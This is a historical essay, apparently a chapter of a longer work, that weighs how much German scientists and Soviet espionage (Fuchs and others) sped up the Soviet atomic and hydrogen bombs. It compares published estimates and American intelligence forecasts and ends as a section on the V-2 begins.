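Some of them went willingly. Heinz Barwich, an unemployed physicist with three small children and a fourth on the way, said the decision was easy. Von Ardenne recalled that Beria asked him to build the bomb itself. He was afraid that anyone who built it would never see Germany again, so he offered to work on enrichment instead. He later said he had wanted to help create a balance of power. Mick does not believe him, and notes that von Ardenne had previously offered his services to the Americans.

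The institutes started slowly because much of their equipment went to other laboratories. Hertz warned that if he had to work with the equipment of 1900, he would produce the physics of 1900. Later, Werner Schütze, in Hertz's institute, built an instrument for measuring enrichment, which the diffusion plant used from the start. Barwich's calculations reduced the number of compressors a plant needed. Two other teams designed barriers for the second diffusion plant. These barriers could more than double the capacity of a plant of the same design if its compressors could handle the higher pressure.

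Accounts differ on whether the Germans helped rescue D-1. In Shamberg's version, they visited for a couple of days, said they were astounded by the size and quality of the plant, and could offer no solution. Oleynikov writes that Hertz, Barwich and the chemist Peter Thiessen stayed for more than a month in 1948, and that Thiessen and a Soviet colleague proposed a way to protect the equipment from corrosion. Oleynikov's version is more convincing because Thiessen received a first-class Stalin Prize in 1951, which the government is unlikely to have given to someone who had not helped.

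Other German groups contributed little to the first bombs. One at Obninsk, southwest of Moscow, studied a type of reactor that did not live up to expectations. Two of its members went on strike in 1948, and one was sentenced to 25 years in the camps. A group under the chemist Max Volmer designed a heavy-water plant for Norilsk, in the Arctic. It opened in 1952 and ran so badly that Oleynikov calls it a worthless investment. The CIA, which knew much less about the plant's operation, believed in 1957 that the plant had greatly helped the Soviet nuclear power program.

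### Steenbeck, Zippe and the centrifuge

A centrifuge separates uranium by spinning the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Fritz Lange, a German émigré, had built one in the Soviet Union around 1940, but it weighed nearly a ton and its prospects were uncertain. In Sukhumi the physicist Max Steenbeck worked out the theory of a much lighter and cheaper machine. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the NKVD had taken from a prisoner-of-war camp, ran the experiments.

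On 1 March 1948 Steenbeck came back from Moscow with a deadline of 1 April to show that his group's centrifuge could separate uranium. If they missed it, the project would end. They succeeded on 21 March. In 1950, when D-1 still had trouble reaching 90 percent, Steenbeck proposed using centrifuges for the last stage of enrichment, but the government did not build them in time to help. The work moved to a Leningrad factory in 1952, and the first pilot plant opened in 1957.

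Zippe returned to the West in 1956 and patented a short version of the machine. In 1991 Nikolai Sinyov, who led the Leningrad designers, accused him of stealing the credit. Sinyov said that the German design had been impractical and that his own team had made it work. He also said the Soviet government had kept quiet about the patent to avoid revealing that it had such advanced technology.

The two men's claims are compatible, and both sides probably contributed to the machine. Zippe says he spent two years in Leningrad experimenting on short centrifuges with Soviet colleagues. He later repeated the work at the University of Virginia, which he could hardly have done if he had only borrowed other people's ideas. Sinyov's team had to turn the experimental machine into one that a factory could make by the thousand. The centrifuge uses a tenth or less of the energy of gaseous diffusion and became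 the basis of enrichment plants in Europe, Japan and Pakistan. It was the Germans' most lasting contribution, but it came too late to affect any of the early Soviet bombs.

### How much time the Germans saved

Oleynikov estimates that German resources, including uranium and a great deal of equipment as well as scientists, saved the Soviet project up to five years. For nearly five years after the war, almost all the project's electronic components came from Germany. The control board at the test site had 200 relays from a V-2 factory, and the people doing bomb calculations used German calculating machines. But it is hard to reach five years by adding up the time saved on each task. Oleynikov argues that without German help the Soviet Union would probably have taken about the ten years that American intelligence expected, but that forecast was not based on a close knowledge of Soviet industry.

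The CIA estimated that Riehl's group had probably brought forward the production of uranium metal by six to twelve months in 1946. It doubted that any Germans had contributed directly to the weapons or the production reactors. F-1 could not start without the metal, so the reactor would probably have started later without Riehl's help.

This saving cannot simply be added to the roughly four months that the German uranium saved on F-1, because Riehl needed uranium to work on and the uranium was useless until someone purified it. The saving was also probably smaller for the bomb than for F-1, because the builders of reactor A did not need its fuel until the spring of 1948, which would have given the metal plant time to catch up. Riehl may therefore have brought the test of RDS-1 forward by several months. The enrichment specialists in Sukhumi probably did not bring it forward, since RDS-1 used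 plutonium.

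## How much time espionage saved on the atomic bomb

Published estimates of how much time stolen documents saved the Soviet Union range from none to more than three years. Nobody can test these estimates directly, because they depend on when the bomb would have been ready without the documents. But historians now know the dates of the Soviet program well enough to work out which estimates are plausible.

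### The published estimates

In November 1950, nine months after Fuchs's arrest, Gordon Dean of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle. The next April, the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy said that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Greenglass and Nunn May had together sped it up by at least 18 months.

Most later writers gave estimates close to this range. Richard Rhodes, in *Dark Sun* (1995), credited the material that Kurchatov read in 1943 with saving about two years by itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) gives "about two years, according to some estimates", without identifying the estimates. The website Weapons and Warfare credits Fuchs and Hall with saving one to two years. Holloway's range is wider. According to the Carnegie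 Quarterly, he thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one.

Russian participants have argued more about who deserves credit for the bomb than about how much time espionage saved. Vyacheslav Trubnikov, the first deputy head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, sided with the physicists Khariton and Smirnov. According to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, he admitted that the scientists had used stolen information but insisted that they had done most of the work.

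| Date | Author | Time saved | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Dean | 1 to 2 years, from Fuchs alone | Judgment, from what Fuchs knew | Dean did not know the Soviet schedule |
| 1951 | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | At least 18 months | Judgment, with a comparison to the American project | Counts Pontecorvo; leaves out Hall |
| 1993 | Khariton and Smirnov | No figure | Participants' account | Concerns credit, not time |
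| 1994 | Holloway | 16 to 40 months (a bomb in 1951 or 1952) | Judgment, after long study of Soviet sources | No calculation |
| 1995 | Rhodes | About 2 years, from the 1943 material alone | Judgment | The project was tiny until August 1945 |
| Mid-1990s | Trubnikov | No figure | Official statement | Concerns credit, not time |
| 2009 | Gordin | Perhaps none, but much uncertainty | Argument from how much checking the papers needed | Most of the checking ran alongside slower work |
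| 2023 | Zhang | No figure, only "more resources and time" | Published Soviet documents | Too vague to test |

Only the committee's staff gave a checkable reason for their estimate. They wrote that if the United States had known early in the war what Moscow learned by the end of 1945, its own project would have been at least 18 months further ahead. One of their main examples was that the Americans had built enrichment plants for three methods, while Moscow could go straight to the best one. But the Americans built those plants at the same time, so leaving out two of them would have saved a lot of money and not necessarily any time. The Soviet government also ended up funding more than one method.

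The staff also counted Pontecorvo, although he reached the Soviet Union a year after the first test and nobody has proved that he spied before then. They did not count Hall or the reactor papers that the GRU obtained in 1944. Their figure could therefore be too high or too low.

These estimates also cover different things. The committee's staff considered the whole program and Moscow's ability to wage atomic war, while Holloway considered the first bomb. Gordin complained to the Carnegie Council that American forecasters in the 1940s argued about "how long" without saying whether they meant a test, a usable weapon or a stockpile. The mines in Saxony and Czechoslovakia mattered far more to the stockpile than any spy did. The calculations below are about the first test.

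Gordin's position is less extreme than his critics and admirers sometimes suggest. He told the Carnegie Council that one piece of spy data was crucial, the warning that plutonium does not work in a gun-type bomb, although a reviewer in the Jackson Free Press concluded from his work that none was. Gordin also said that the Soviet Union would probably have made a bomb without spies "in not much longer", which still implies some delay.

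### Which task came last

The date of the first test depended mainly on when both the design and the plutonium were ready, and on how long it then took to assemble the bomb and prepare the test. Metallurgists finished the plutonium parts in early August 1949 and KB-11 tested the bomb on August 29, so assembly and preparation took about a month. KB-11 finished the design some time between March, when it missed a deadline, and August.

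American analysts reached the same conclusion about plutonium by reasoning backwards. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written eight weeks after the test, inferred that a production reactor must have been running since about October 1948. This was close, since Reactor A had started in June but lost two to three months to repairs. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that the reactor was shut for a year, but that cannot be right, because it would have left only about two months to make the plutonium.

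The stolen design may well have saved time, even though the plutonium came last. The design was ready by the summer of 1949 partly because KB-11 had the American one to work from. Without it, the plutonium might well have been ready before the design. The physicists had at most five months to spare, from March to August, so an extra year of design work would have delayed the test by seven to twelve months.

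### If only the design had been missing

If Soviet spies had delivered everything except the design of the plutonium bomb, Kurchatov would still have chosen plutonium and graphite, the German uranium would still have arrived, and reactor A would have started on the same day. But KB-11 would have begun with a plutonium gun, the design Soviet physicists had in mind before the reports on implosion arrived.

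The Soviet physicists would have found sooner or later that a gun-type plutonium bomb would not work. Plutonium from a reactor gives off stray neutrons that set off the chain reaction while the two pieces are still coming together, so the bomb fizzles. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that this was completely new to the Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium samples to test for it.

Without espionage, Soviet physicists would have had their first chance to detect spontaneous fission in plutonium around the end of 1947, when chemists extracted tiny amounts of plutonium from F-1's uranium. Flyorov and Petrzhak, who had discovered spontaneous fission in uranium, would have known what to look for. But F-1 ran at high power only in short bursts, and plutonium made that way splits spontaneously much less often than plutonium from a reactor run steadily at high power. The physicists might therefore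 have missed the effect until the separation plant delivered its first plutonium in February 1949.

The Soviets would then have had to think of implosion and make it work. Los Alamos needed about a year after it reorganized around the method in 1944, though a small group there had already been studying it. Even with the stolen description, KB-11 took three years from its June 1946 order. Part of that time went into building a laboratory from nothing, which KB-11 would have had to do for the gun design too. The table shows the test date if implosion had taken one, two or three years, allowing a month for the final stage.

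| Time needed for implosion | Problem found at the end of 1947 | Problem found at the end of February 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | August 1949 (no delay) | March 1950 (7 months late) |
| Two years | January 1950 (5 months late) | March 1951 (19 months late) |
| Three years | January 1951 (17 months late) | March 1952 (31 months late) |

Two years seems the most likely of the three. To finish in one year, KB-11 would have had to match Los Alamos, which had far better equipment and much of the scientific talent of Europe and America. Three years would mean that KB-11 had gained almost nothing from its earlier work on explosives, instruments and calculations. On this reckoning, the stolen design saved between 5 and 19 months. Dean's estimate of one to two years overlaps the upper part of that range. For Gordin's "perhaps none" to be right, the Soviets would have needed a good deal of luck.

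### If the plutonium route had been missing too

Kurchatov also learned from the reports of 1942 and 1943 that a reactor could make an explosive and that graphite would work in such a reactor. Without the reports, he would probably have learned both facts from the Smyth Report in August 1945, 29 months after his assessments of March 1943.

He would have lost far less than 29 months, because the project was still small and accomplished little in that time. Its most useful industrial result was a way to make graphite pure enough for a reactor. That work would probably have gone faster if it had begun after Hiroshima with the state's full support, but the F-1 reactor started only 16 months after the bombing. A delay of six months to a year in producing plutonium is a reasonable guess.

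This is hard to reconcile with Rhodes's estimate that the 1943 material alone saved two years. That estimate can hold for the first test only if nearly all of the 29-month head start lasted until 1949, even though the factories and mines that determined the pace still had to be built.

A delay in making plutonium would also have delayed the discovery that it does not work in a gun-type bomb. The plutonium delay and the delay in developing implosion therefore add up, whereas delays in a project often overlap. If developing implosion took two years, a six-month delay in the plutonium would have made the test 11 to 25 months late in total, and a one-year delay would have made it 17 to 31 months late. The first Soviet test would then have come between the summer of 1950 and the spring of 1952.

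The Soviet Union was unlikely to take much longer than that, because it could also have built a uranium bomb. KB-11 worked on a uranium-235 gun bomb until 1948, and Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that this would have been the first bomb if enough highly enriched uranium had been available earlier. The diffusion plant could make highly enriched uranium by 1950, or by 1951 in Holloway's account, and KB-11 tested a bomb containing some in 1951. A gun bomb needs much more of it, but a government with no working plutonium bomb could have put the plant's entire output into one. The Soviet Union would probably have had a uranium bomb in 1951 or 1952. These dates match Holloway's, which supports his estimate even though he published no calculation for it.

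All of this assumes that the American government published the Smyth Report. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that Soviet planners could get most of what they needed from open sources, including how many plants to build and the order of the main processes. But Barton Bernstein, in the discussion by Schweber and colleagues, says it is still rather unclear how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb.

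Much of the spies' material overlapped with what later became public, which affects how much time they can be credited with saving. When two sources give the same information, losing either one causes no delay, but losing both may. The information is still useful, even though neither source can be credited separately with the full time saved. After the Smyth Report was published in August 1945, the spies' reports on the plutonium route were largely duplicates of public information. Their description of implosion was not, because the Smyth Report had left it out.

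### RDS-2 and the British bomb

*Weapons and Warfare* argues that Kurchatov's team would eventually have succeeded without intelligence, then mentions RDS-2, the Soviet-designed bomb that KB-11 tested on 24 September 1951. As a rough check, if September 1951 is taken as the latest date for an independent Soviet bomb, the stolen design saved at most about two years.

The date of RDS-2 is a poor limit, however. The designers might have needed longer without the practice they got on RDS-1. But copying the American design had taken years that they could have spent on their own, and a cruder bomb than RDS-2 might have been ready sooner. These errors work in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger. RDS-2 also used materials from plants whose methods the spies had helped to choose, so its date cannot be used to estimate how much time the choice of plutonium saved.

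Britain tested its first atomic bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, more than three years after the first Soviet test, even though British scientists knew far more about the American bomb than Kurchatov did. About two dozen members of the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who led the British bomb design. They brought home tacit knowledge as well as facts. Fuchs also ran theoretical physics at Britain's main atomic laboratory until his arrest.

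| Interval | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| From the decision to build a bomb to the first test | 48 months (from August 1945) | 69 months (from January 1947) |
| From the first large plutonium reactor to the first test | 14 months (from June 1948) | 24 months (from October 1950) |

Britain took longer than the Soviet Union because it was short of money and never gave its project the people and materials that Stalin gave his. Its better information did not make up for these shortages. This is evidence against explaining the speed of the Soviet program mainly by espionage. It does not show that the information was worth little, since nobody knows how long Britain would have taken without its Los Alamos veterans.

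### What the American forecasts can and cannot show

American forecasts of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb are another possible yardstick. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that predictions ranged from two years to never. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told Congress in the fall of 1945 that the Soviet Union might need two and a half years. Groves eventually settled on 20 years, though Bernstein notes that Groves also gave estimates of 10 years and of 5 to 20 years that fall.

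According to Gordin, forecasters had only two examples to go on. The United States had made a bomb in three and a half years, and Germany had never made one. They had to guess about Soviet science, the supply of uranium and the extent of the spying. They also found it hard to persuade one another. Groves expected the Soviets to take 20 years because he believed that he controlled nearly all the world's uranium, but this was secret, so he could not give it as his reason.

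Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the agency's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb. In October 1946, analysts at the CIA's predecessor expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, the newly founded CIA doubted that there would be one before 1953. Its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The analysts repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

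The analysts' forecast of mid-1953 was almost four years later than the real date. Steury points out that they did not believe espionage had helped the Soviet Union at all, a view they held until at least 1950. Their forecast might therefore seem to show how long the Soviet Union would have taken by itself, and the difference might seem to be the time saved by the spies and the captured Germans.

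The forecast was wrong mainly because the analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which led them to think that Soviet reactors would run short of uranium. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for as much as 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts still decided that the Soviet Union did not have the ore for such a program and kept their forecast.

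The analysts' knowledge of the American project helped them more than their knowledge of geology. In June 1947 they assumed that Soviet scientists had at best just started a small reactor like the one in Chicago. The United States had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to its first test, so they calculated January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet test. But the Soviet reactor, F-1, had started in December 1946. Counting 31 months from then gives July 1949, one month before the actual Soviet test.

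The match is partly luck, because the two countries had different advantages. Still, it shows that a forecaster who knew nothing about Fuchs could have come very close.

By July 1949, even the uranium supply was no longer a good reason to expect a long wait for a Soviet bomb. An estimate from that month, published by the National Security Archive, put the Soviet stock of uranium oxide at 1,325 tons or more, which contains over five times as much uranium as the reactors F-1 and A combined. Its analysts also had evidence of a finished plant that looked designed to extract plutonium. They allowed that the Soviet Union might have built it before it had any plutonium to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

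Historians disagree about why the forecasts failed. Vince Houghton, in *The Nuclear Spies*, blames the breakup of the centralized intelligence system that Groves had built. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Book Review Roundtable*, think he overstates the role of organization. They stress how hard it was to get information out of Stalin's Soviet Union, and how few independent scientists the government consulted after the war. Analysts had good information about Bitterfeld but set it aside, so the point about outside scientists is the more convincing of the two. The roundtable also repeats a claim that in July 1949 the CIA ruled out a Soviet bomb before mid-1951, but the published text of the forecast gives mid-1950 as the earliest date.

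The British Joint Intelligence Committee came closer, forecasting a bomb by January 1951, though it too relied mainly on the supposed shortage of uranium. The second Soviet test came as less of a surprise. In its *Soviet Atomic Energy Estimate* (October 1951), the CIA told the National Security Council that, on preliminary information, it saw no reason to change its forecast of the Soviet program.

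### What certainty was worth

Gordin concedes in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty," and this may be the most important part of his argument. If the six outcomes in the table for a missing design were equally likely, the average delay would be about 13 months. But the outcomes range from no delay to more than two and a half years, and nobody in Moscow could have known which to expect. With the American design, the physicists mostly had to wait for plutonium.

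Knowing that the American methods worked also made it safer to choose a site for the plutonium works before any Soviet reactor had run. Without evidence that a graphite reactor would run and that its plutonium would work in a bomb, the government would have committed tens of thousands of workers to an unproven method. Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the Smyth Report provided much of this evidence from August 1945, so the spies deserve only part of the credit.

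The largest claim about the value of an early bomb is that it helped bring about the Korean War. Stalin at first refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared that the United States would intervene. He changed his mind in early 1950. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev argue in *Spies* that he did so partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. If they are right, even a short delay could have mattered. The invasion began in June 1950, so a test in March 1951 would have come nine months into the war.

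Gordin told the Carnegie Council that historians have a lot of evidence that the test was a major motive for the North Korean attack, but that the question remains unclear without the North Korean archives. He said Stalin approved the attack knowing that he had no bombs left, because he had exploded the only one. This was true in September 1949 but not the following spring, since the Soviet Union had completed five more by March 1950. Five bombs were still very few compared with the American arsenal, and Stalin had no good way of delivering them to the United States.

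Stalin also had other reasons to change his mind. American troops had left South Korea in the summer of 1949, and the communists had won the civil war in China that October. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left Korea outside the line he said the United States would defend. A Soviet summary of Stalin's talks that spring with Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, mentions the bomb, but only as one more thing likely to make the Americans hesitate, after the Chinese victory and the new Soviet alliance with China.

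Holloway's account also makes it harder to see the bomb as the decisive reason. According to the Carnegie Quarterly, he concluded from the secrecy around the test that Stalin did not think the bomb had made the Soviet Union secure. A government that wanted to deter the United States would normally have announced its new weapon. Stalin did not, and the world learned of the test from Truman after an American aircraft detected the fallout.

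The bomb probably made Stalin somewhat more willing to risk the war, but the changes in China and in American policy are enough to explain why he approved it. The war might well have happened without a Soviet bomb, and on the estimates above, the Soviet Union could then have remained without one for much of the fighting.

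## The hydrogen bomb, where stolen ideas ran out

Fuchs gave Moscow a description of a working atomic bomb, but the early American plan he passed on for a hydrogen bomb did not work. By the time American physicists found a better idea, he was in a British prison.

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist at Los Alamos, had wanted to build one since 1942. Physicists later called his first plan the classical Super.

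### What Fuchs passed on

In April 1946 Teller chaired a secret conference at Los Alamos to review the Super. Fuchs attended (Hirsch and Mathews 1990, *The H-Bomb*) but left for Britain that June. He had no contact with American work on the hydrogen bomb after 1946 (Wellerstein and Geist 2017, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*), so his knowledge of it grew out of date.

*Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* gives the fullest account of what reached Moscow. Its author, Goncharov, worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later used the archives. Soviet intelligence had an outline of the Super by September 1945. That November, Beria sent Yakov Terletskii to Copenhagen to ask Niels Bohr about it, among other things. Bohr thought a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal". His answer strengthened the case for putting everything into the atomic bomb first, though it did not settle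 the matter.

In London on 28 September 1947, the KGB officer Aleksandr Feklisov asked Fuchs ten questions, the first about the superbomb. Feklisov was not a physicist and could report the answers only roughly. On 13 March 1948 Fuchs gave him documents instead, and five weeks later Stalin, Molotov and Beria had a Russian translation. They took it as a sign that the United States might be pulling ahead.

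On 10 June the Council of Ministers ordered KB-11 to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. It also gave the Academy's Physics Institute 48 hours to set up a group under the physicist Igor Tamm to help with the theory. The decree provided a separate room for one of the group's members, Andrei Sakharov.

The plan that started all this was two years old. In it, the Los Alamos physicists had assumed a step that nobody had shown to be possible.

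### The Tube and the Layer Cake

Zeldovich had been leading a small team on the problem in Moscow since June 1946. The team's design, the Soviet counterpart of the Super, became known as the Tube. In November 1947 the team reported that the design could work if measurements it still lacked turned out favorably.

In the autumn of 1948, while checking Zeldovich's calculations as a member of Tamm's group, Sakharov thought of a different bomb. He called it Sloika, after a cheap layered pastry, and English-speaking writers usually call it the Layer Cake. Teller had proposed something similar in 1946, but Goncharov concludes that Sakharov had the idea independently. The secrecy rules support this conclusion. An intelligence report of October 1947 may have contained a hint of Teller's scheme, but Tamm's group, unlike Zeldovich, did not have permission to read such material.

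The secrecy rules could be absurd. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm see some American measurements. Two officials objected to showing the documents to "extra" people, so Tamm was given the numbers without being told their source. He received them on 27 April, twelve days after an American journal had published similar measurements.

Stolen material helped the Layer Cake indirectly. In June 1949 Sakharov visited KB-11 and studied RDS-1, the copy of the American atomic bomb. His group then reworked its design to use methods that KB-11 had already mastered.

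Beria made no further decisions until President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb. The Special Committee took up the subject within four days, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*. On 26 February the government ordered KB-11 to develop both the Layer Cake and the Tube. By then Moscow had lost Fuchs, who had supplied the idea for the Tube and had confessed in January.

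KB-11 was supposed to test a model of the Layer Cake in June 1952 but did not do so until 12 August 1953. The explosion was equal to about 400,000 tons of TNT, some 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. American experts have often refused to call it a true hydrogen bomb, because the power of such a bomb can be raised almost without limit and the Layer Cake's could not. J. Carson Mark, a weapons designer at Los Alamos, was more relaxed about the name: "Want to call that a hydrogen bomb? Well, why not?"

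### An inherited mistake

The Americans found out in 1950 that the Super would not work. Stanislaw Ulam, Cornelius Everett and Enrico Fermi did the first calculations, and computer calculations confirmed their result at the end of the year. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in a secret history in 1952 that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". Hirsch and Mathews obtained a censored copy of the history decades later.

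In March 1951 Ulam and Teller wrote up a quite different idea, which became the basis of modern hydrogen bombs. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952.

Moscow knew none of this. Groups at five Soviet institutes worked on the Tube, and KB-11 did not decide to give it up until December 1953, three years after the Americans had reached the same conclusion. The Soviets had copied Teller's mistake along with his plan and had to discover it themselves. Fuchs's arrest may have made little difference here, because he was working in Britain without access to American research and would probably not have heard that his information was wrong.

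The atomic bomb had carried less risk of this kind, because the Americans had already exploded the original. The stolen papers on the Super came from the same excellent source as before, but nobody had ever exploded one.

Bethe thought that if the Soviets had followed Fuchs, they would have "wasted a lot of effort on a project without military significance". He was partly right, but the Soviet government had hedged by also funding the Layer Cake and, in case both hydrogen bombs failed, a very powerful atomic bomb. The wrong plan also had one good result, since it was the reason the government brought Tamm and Sakharov into the work. Many theorists lost years of work to it, though it probably did not delay the program by three years.

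Teller disputed Bethe's view that Fuchs had known little. The quarrel was political as well as technical, because if Fuchs had given away something valuable, the scientists who had opposed a crash program in the 1940s might have squandered an American lead. Teller had a point, since Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had in 1946 devised a way of starting the Super that Goncharov regards as a forerunner of the 1951 idea. Fuchs included it in the papers he handed over in 1948.

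The Soviet physicists did not recognize the value of Fuchs's idea, which had reached Moscow as part of a plan that did not work. A December 1950 report by Khariton shows that they preferred a simpler starting method and kept Fuchs's version as a backup, without doing the analysis that would have shown its value. The Americans chose the Fuchs version for a test in May 1951, three years after Moscow received it, and preparing for that test helped lead them to the breakthrough.

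### The idea of 1954

The Soviets also made mistakes of their own. After the test of August 1953, Sakharov promised a much more powerful Layer Cake, and in November the government ordered KB-11 to build it. Goncharov writes that the designers soon saw little promise in it but had to continue because of the decree. Wellerstein and Geist take a kinder view, noting that the enlarged bomb was ready for testing by August 1955. The government never tested it, because by then KB-11 had a better design.

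Soviet physicists had discussed what they called a two-stage bomb since 1952. On 14 January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov sent Khariton a memo with a sketch of one, but the key idea was still missing, and they seriously doubted that their version would work.

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off its largest explosion yet. According to Goncharov, this convinced the physicists at KB-11 that an effective method existed. They had just ruled out the Tube and knew the limits of the Layer Cake, so they concluded that the Americans must have built a two-stage bomb. They found the key idea in March or April. On 22 November 1955 an aircraft dropped the finished bomb, RDS-37, over the test site in Kazakhstan. The designers had cut its power by about half to protect people in the region, and it exploded with the force of 1.6 million tons of TNT.

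Soviet physicists therefore learned from the American test that the problem had a solution, a fact no security service could have kept secret. They used their own failures to work out where to look for it.

The American dates in the table come mostly from Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*.

| Interval | United States | Soviet Union |
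|---|---|---|
| First atomic test to first two-stage test | 88 months (July 1945 to November 1952) | 75 months (August 1949 to November 1955) |
| Government order to key idea | 14 months (from January 1950) | 49 to 50 months (from February 1950) |
| Giving up the first plan to key idea | About 3 months (from the end of 1950) | 3 to 4 months (from December 1953) |
| Key idea to first test | 20 months | 19 to 20 months |
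| First two-stage test to first drop from an aircraft | 42 months (to May 1956) | None (the same test) |

The Soviet Union fell behind the United States on the hydrogen bomb before its physicists found the key idea. From then on, Soviet physicists and engineers took as long as the Americans had. Physicists in both countries found the idea within a few months of giving up their first plan, which suggests that the plan had been holding them back. But these are only two cases, and the American explosion also spurred on the Soviet physicists during those months.

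The Soviet lag shrank from 49 months for the first atomic bomb to 36 months for the two-stage bomb, even though the stolen material was much worse. Goncharov says the Soviet Union had caught up by 1955. That is generous, because the United States had tested several large hydrogen bombs in 1954.

### Whether fallout gave away the secret

Hirsch and Mathews proposed in 1990 that the Soviets had learned the key idea from the American test of November 1952. Wind carries radioactive debris from a large explosion around the world, and a good laboratory can infer a lot about the bomb from it. Bethe told them the debris could "definitely" have helped. He also said British scientists had told him they got the idea from the debris of a 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had shared with them. Vannevar Bush, who had headed American military research during the war, and Robert Oppenheimer had worried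 before the 1952 test about what its fallout might reveal, and wanted to postpone it.

All of this shows that the Soviets could have learned the secret from fallout. Hirsch and Mathews admitted they did not know whether the Soviets had, and Bethe said he could not prove it.

The editors of a Soviet physics journal printed a translation in May 1991, hoping that the country's weapons designers would reply. Five years later, the designers gave their own account in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996). Khariton was in a position to know what had happened, but his laboratory's reputation was at stake.

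A secret report from the time is better evidence because it wasn't written to win a public argument. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) describes the first systematic Soviet study of American fallout, which began in March 1954. Soviet scientists had collected debris from the 1952 test only in March 1953, about four months after the explosion, and the sample was roughly one percent of what a thorough analysis required.

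The 1954 study collected much more material, using aircraft with filters that flew about 390,000 kilometers over the Soviet Union and China. Yet Kurchatov and his colleagues concluded that the new American bombs resembled the Layer Cake, the Soviet bomb of August 1953. If they could not recognize the American design from this material, they are very unlikely to have recognized it from the small amount collected in 1952.

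Goncharov's dates also count against the theory. If the physicists had learned the key idea from fallout in early 1953, they would hardly have kept working on the Tube until December or written the January 1954 memo without it.

### The lost document and the unnamed spy

On the night of 6–7 January 1953, the Princeton physicist John Wheeler lost a top-secret document about the new hydrogen bomb on a train (American Institute of Physics, *How the Nation's Hydrogen Bomb Secrets Disappeared*, 2019). The FBI investigated but never found out what happened to it. In *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, Gorelik (2020) thinks the history of the physics may point to a likely answer.

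The loss is well documented, but the claim that a Soviet agent picked up the document is conjecture. The dates also make it hard to believe that the document helped KB-11, because its physicists would have had to have the answer for more than a year without using it.

In *The Nuclear Express*, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman instead blamed an unnamed spy at Los Alamos. Historians called their case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). A spy who reported in the spring of 1954 would at least fit the dates. Hardly any papers survive from those weeks, because the work moved too fast for formal reports. Lev Feoktistov, one of the physicists, recalled rumors that credited Zeldovich, Sakharov, both or somebody else.

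Wellerstein and Geist find no evidence of such a spy in the declassified files. They also report that after building their own two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists were still unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle, which is hard to explain if they had taken the idea from an American bomb. They add that the security services would have enjoyed claiming the credit once Sakharov became a dissident, but this argument is weaker, since a service may keep quiet to protect a source. On present evidence, KB-11 most likely found the idea itself.

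By 1954 it had the people to do so. The main report on RDS-37 named 31 theoretical physicists, many of whom had learned their trade on the earlier bombs. They predicted its power to within about 10 percent, while American physicists had been wrong by a factor of two or more in some of their 1954 tests. Soviet industry was also ready, because the government had ordered production of the fusion fuel for the Layer Cake in 1950, two years before the United States began building a large plant for it. The Americans had to wait for fuel once they had the idea, but KB-11 already had a supply.

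## Rebuilding the V-2 in Germany and Russia

Soviet engineers learned to build the V-2 from pieces of the missile, the test stands and factories the Germans had used, and some of the people who had worked there, rather than from stolen plans as in the bomb program. They spent nearly two years in Germany putting these together before they tried to build the missile in the Soviet Union.

### Soviet rocketry and the purges

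Soviet engineers had been building rockets since the early 1930s. In Moscow, a group of enthusiasts called GIRD worked in a wine cellar, and its members sometimes sold family valuables to pay for experiments. Its leader from 1932 was Sergei Korolev, an aeronautical engineer in his twenties. *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000), a history of the Soviet space program, reports that the group launched the first Soviet liquid-fuelled rocket on 17 August 1933 and that it rose about 400 meters. In Leningrad, Valentin Glushko was designing rocket engines at an army laboratory. That autumn, at the urging of Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the government merged GIRD and the laboratory into one institute.

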